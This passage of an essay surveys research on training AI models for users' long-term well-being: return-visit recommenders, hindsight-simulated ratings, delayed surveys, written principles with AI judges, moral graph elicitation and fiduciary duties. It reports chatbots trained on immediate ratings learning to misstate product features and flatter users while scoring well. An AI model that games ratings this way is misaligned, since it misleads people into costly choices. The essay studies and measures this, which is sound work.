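Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model but look at when people come back rather than how long they stay. They assume that a session can bring someone back in two ways. The pull of impulse is strong at first and soon fades, while the pull of utility, meaning real benefit to the user, lasts longer. A user's rate of visits is a base rate plus a contribution from every past session:

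Contribution of one session = I × a × e^(−at) + U × b × e^(−bt)

Here t is the time since the session, I and U are the strengths of impulse and utility, and a and b set how fast each fades. The researchers' simulations mostly used a = 4 and b = 1. If t is in days and I and U are equal, impulse contributes four times as much as utility immediately after a session, but only a fifth as much a day later. If Ruth reopens the app within the hour, the model attributes her return mostly to impulse, but if she returns the next evening, it attributes it mostly to utility. The software then identifies the kinds of content that tend to come before the later returns and recommends more of that content.

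Return visits are as easy to log as clicks and may be a better measure of whether users benefit. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough data on return visits will separate utility from impulse. One assumption is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, which is unlikely to hold for a feed that keeps learning from her. They tested the method only on simulated users who followed their model exactly. In those tests, it found the most useful items available, while ranking by impulse and utility combined produced little more than half as much utility when the two conflicted even slightly.

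"Enough data" may mean a great deal of data. One of the simulations used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A company could pool data from users who seem alike, but it might then miss what is unusual about each of them.

The model also leaves out long-term addiction. Like simpler measures of retention, it would count repeated use as utility even when people return out of lasting habit or because their friends use the same app.

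### Asking people once they know what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes. Suppose Ruth wants a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot wrongly tells her that one model has it. She rates the conversation highly and buys the wrong television.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, bases the rating on a simulated outcome, so no one has to wait for a real one. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing the result. The chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

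Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task and a larger language model in place of human evaluators. They scored each shopping customer's outcome as −1 if the purchase lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. A customer who paid £500 when a suitable item was available for £400 therefore scored 0.8. Training the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings raised its ratings but lowered customers' average score to below zero, whereas training it on ratings given in hindsight raised both.

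They then had 200 people shop with the help of one chatbot or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots on ordinary user feedback would have seen the one that misled people score 0.05 points higher. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the timing of a rating can matter more than who gives it. Training on hindsight also made the model hallucinate somewhat less on a separate benchmark, though its sycophancy score there fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

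The experiment was an easy case because a table listed every product's features and the customer's needs were fixed in advance. No such table exists for how Ruth's sister will react. If a simulator always predicted that families make up within a week, every angry message would look harmless, and the chatbot would learn to draft them. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot has no incentive to create such an error, but training would still pass the error on to it.

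The alternative is to ask real people later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that chatbot providers offer an optional mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, and contact users who agree to it days or weeks after a conversation. The questions could cover regret, clarity, or progress towards a goal. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

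- Scores for single replies, based on habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.
- A model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out.
- Comparisons of whole conversations by their actual results, for example preferring those that people regretted less.

The second could help with the problem that a late outcome can't be traced to a single reply. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that Ruth will be glad of her conversation in six months. The chatbot asks why her sister cancelled, and the prediction rises to 70%, so that reply gets a reward of 0.10. Then it drafts an angry message, and the prediction falls to 45%, so that reply gets a reward of -0.25. When Ruth answers the survey, her answer replaces the last prediction, as 1 if she is glad and 0 if she isn't. The rewards then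 add up to the outcome minus the original 0.60. Because the chatbot had no influence over that first prediction, spreading the reward across replies doesn't change which conversations get the highest total reward.

This technique makes a late signal easier to learn from, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as good and collect enough real ones to train the predictor. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers will be sparse and biased, and that collecting them raises privacy problems. To ask Ruth in the spring about her quarrel, a company has to keep a record of it until then. Their paper is a proposal, and they haven't tested any of the three signals.

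### Written principles and AI judges

Developers have taken the quicker route of writing down how a good assistant behaves and training models to comply. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate interests, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter people or to encourage emotional dependence at the expense of their other relationships.

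To turn such a document into a training signal, a developer gives a language model the relevant principle and two answers, and asks which answer follows the principle better. The developer can then fit a reward model to these judgments, just as it would to Imran's. An AI judge could check in seconds, and at almost no cost, whether a reply asked about the sister's side of the story, without waiting to see the consequences. The developer also chooses what the judge assesses, so the judge need not reward a reply for being pleasant.

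OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5, according to the model's August 2025 system card. On OpenAI's test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. That December, Anthropic published a harder test, in which its models continued real conversations that had already become sycophantic. They corrected course in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model.

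The companies have measured what their models write, but the documents contain only intentions, not measurements, on whether people end up better off. Less flattery plausibly helps, but the trials of friendlier and colder chatbots are a reason for caution, since large differences in manner had little detectable effect on people's emotional health.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that written principles are precise enough. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or only explain the concepts, and it could defend any of these as helpful. If it chooses badly, its developers can't easily tell which principle it misread, and a new rule may conflict with the old ones in ways they didn't foresee. This criticism applies most strongly to short lists of principles.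 Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons behind much of its guidance, which should reduce the ambiguity, though the model still has to interpret it.

A more basic objection is that an AI judge's score is another easily measured proxy. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges predict people's reactions, using answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. Four language models tried to pick the answer with the most votes out of four real answers to the same question. They succeeded between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers also asked models to write answers that would attract more votes. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning, whereas the real answers with the most votes tended to be more emotional and vivid.

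Votes aren't the same as well-being, so the answers the judges prefer might still be better for readers. Someone with a slipping bicycle chain, for example, probably needs a dull list of steps. People's reactions were also inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 annotators to choose between AI-written answers and real ones, they chose the AI-written answer about 60% of the time. The study shows that developers can't assume AI judges will choose as people do, but it doesn't establish that the judges are wrong about what is good for people.

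A developer could check a judge's scores by comparing them with what users report weeks later. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about the signal that is easiest for them to collect, the scores for single replies. A developer that trains on a judge's score and then reports progress on a similar score hasn't made that comparison, and Goodhart's law gives it reason to worry that the judge's scores no longer match users' later reports.

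### Asking what people care about

Edelman and colleagues propose building the standard from "thick" models of value, which are meant to separate people's values from the impulses and social pressure that also shape their preferences. These models limit what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another, without specifying which values people should hold.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone begins with a slogan or a verdict, the model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. One participant who wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible turned out to care about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants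 then look at pairs of the values gathered in these interviews and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgments link the values in a graph, and the method selects the values that people most often regard as wiser for that situation.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the figure measures only whether people accept the standard. It doesn't show that they would fare better with a chatbot trained on it, and the method stops before that training. The method does correct the question that developers ask, but they would still have to wait as long to see the consequences.

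Edelman and colleagues also address profit, which could keep a company from using a good signal even if it had one. They imagine an AI intermediary that bargains on behalf of thousands of customers and pays an assistant's developer according to how much the assistant has helped those customers, judged by their own values. Developers would then earn more by helping people, but also by inflating the assessment, so the scheme would need a measure of well-being that was harder to manipulate than any developer needs today. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

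### Who decides what is good for Ruth?

All these proposals require someone to define well-being, and for a commercial chatbot that will usually be the developer. A company with hundreds of millions of users could press one view of friendship, ambition or faith on all of them in the name of their well-being. Economists who distrusted planners relied on people's choices to avoid a similar danger.

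Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already make this choice, because when they train on immediate approval they also decide whose interests count, and over what period, without telling anyone. This is fair, although approval does at least come from the users themselves. They propose making the choice visible and leaving it to the user. She could ask for a concierge that does what she says, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to her own goals, and she could overrule it or switch modes.

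This would let Ruth decide at lunchtime to have a coach in the evening, much as people in the screen-time experiment set their own limits. But she could also switch to the concierge as soon as the coach asked about her sister, and the people who would gain most from being challenged may never turn the coach on. The paper acknowledges that defaults and labels would also steer people, and says that somebody should audit them.

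How much a developer imposes also depends on the measure it uses. Anderson and colleagues mention two established questionnaires. In the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with statements about their life as a whole, and they decide for themselves what matters in it. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so it has something like an objective list built in. A developer that wanted to impose as little as possible would prefer the first, or would just ask whether people regretted following the advice. But it would then miss harms that people don't notice, such as the false beliefs that some of Claude's users seemed happy to have adopted.

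Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem. Doctors, trustees and financial advisers are often fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. Benthall and Shekman explain that courts and legislators have turned these broad duties into specific ones for each profession. For example, a trustee who manages someone's money must follow accepted methods of investing instead of a personal theory of what is good for the beneficiary.

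The duty of care would be hard to apply to Ruth's chatbot, because no profession has an equivalent standard for advice about a quarrel between sisters. The duty of loyalty may be easier to apply, because it requires the adviser to put the client's interests ahead of its own. A regulator wouldn't need to settle what a good life is for Ruth before forbidding a company to keep her talking to meet a target for daily users. That ban would rule out some training signals, but developers would still have to work out which of two well-meant replies would serve her better.
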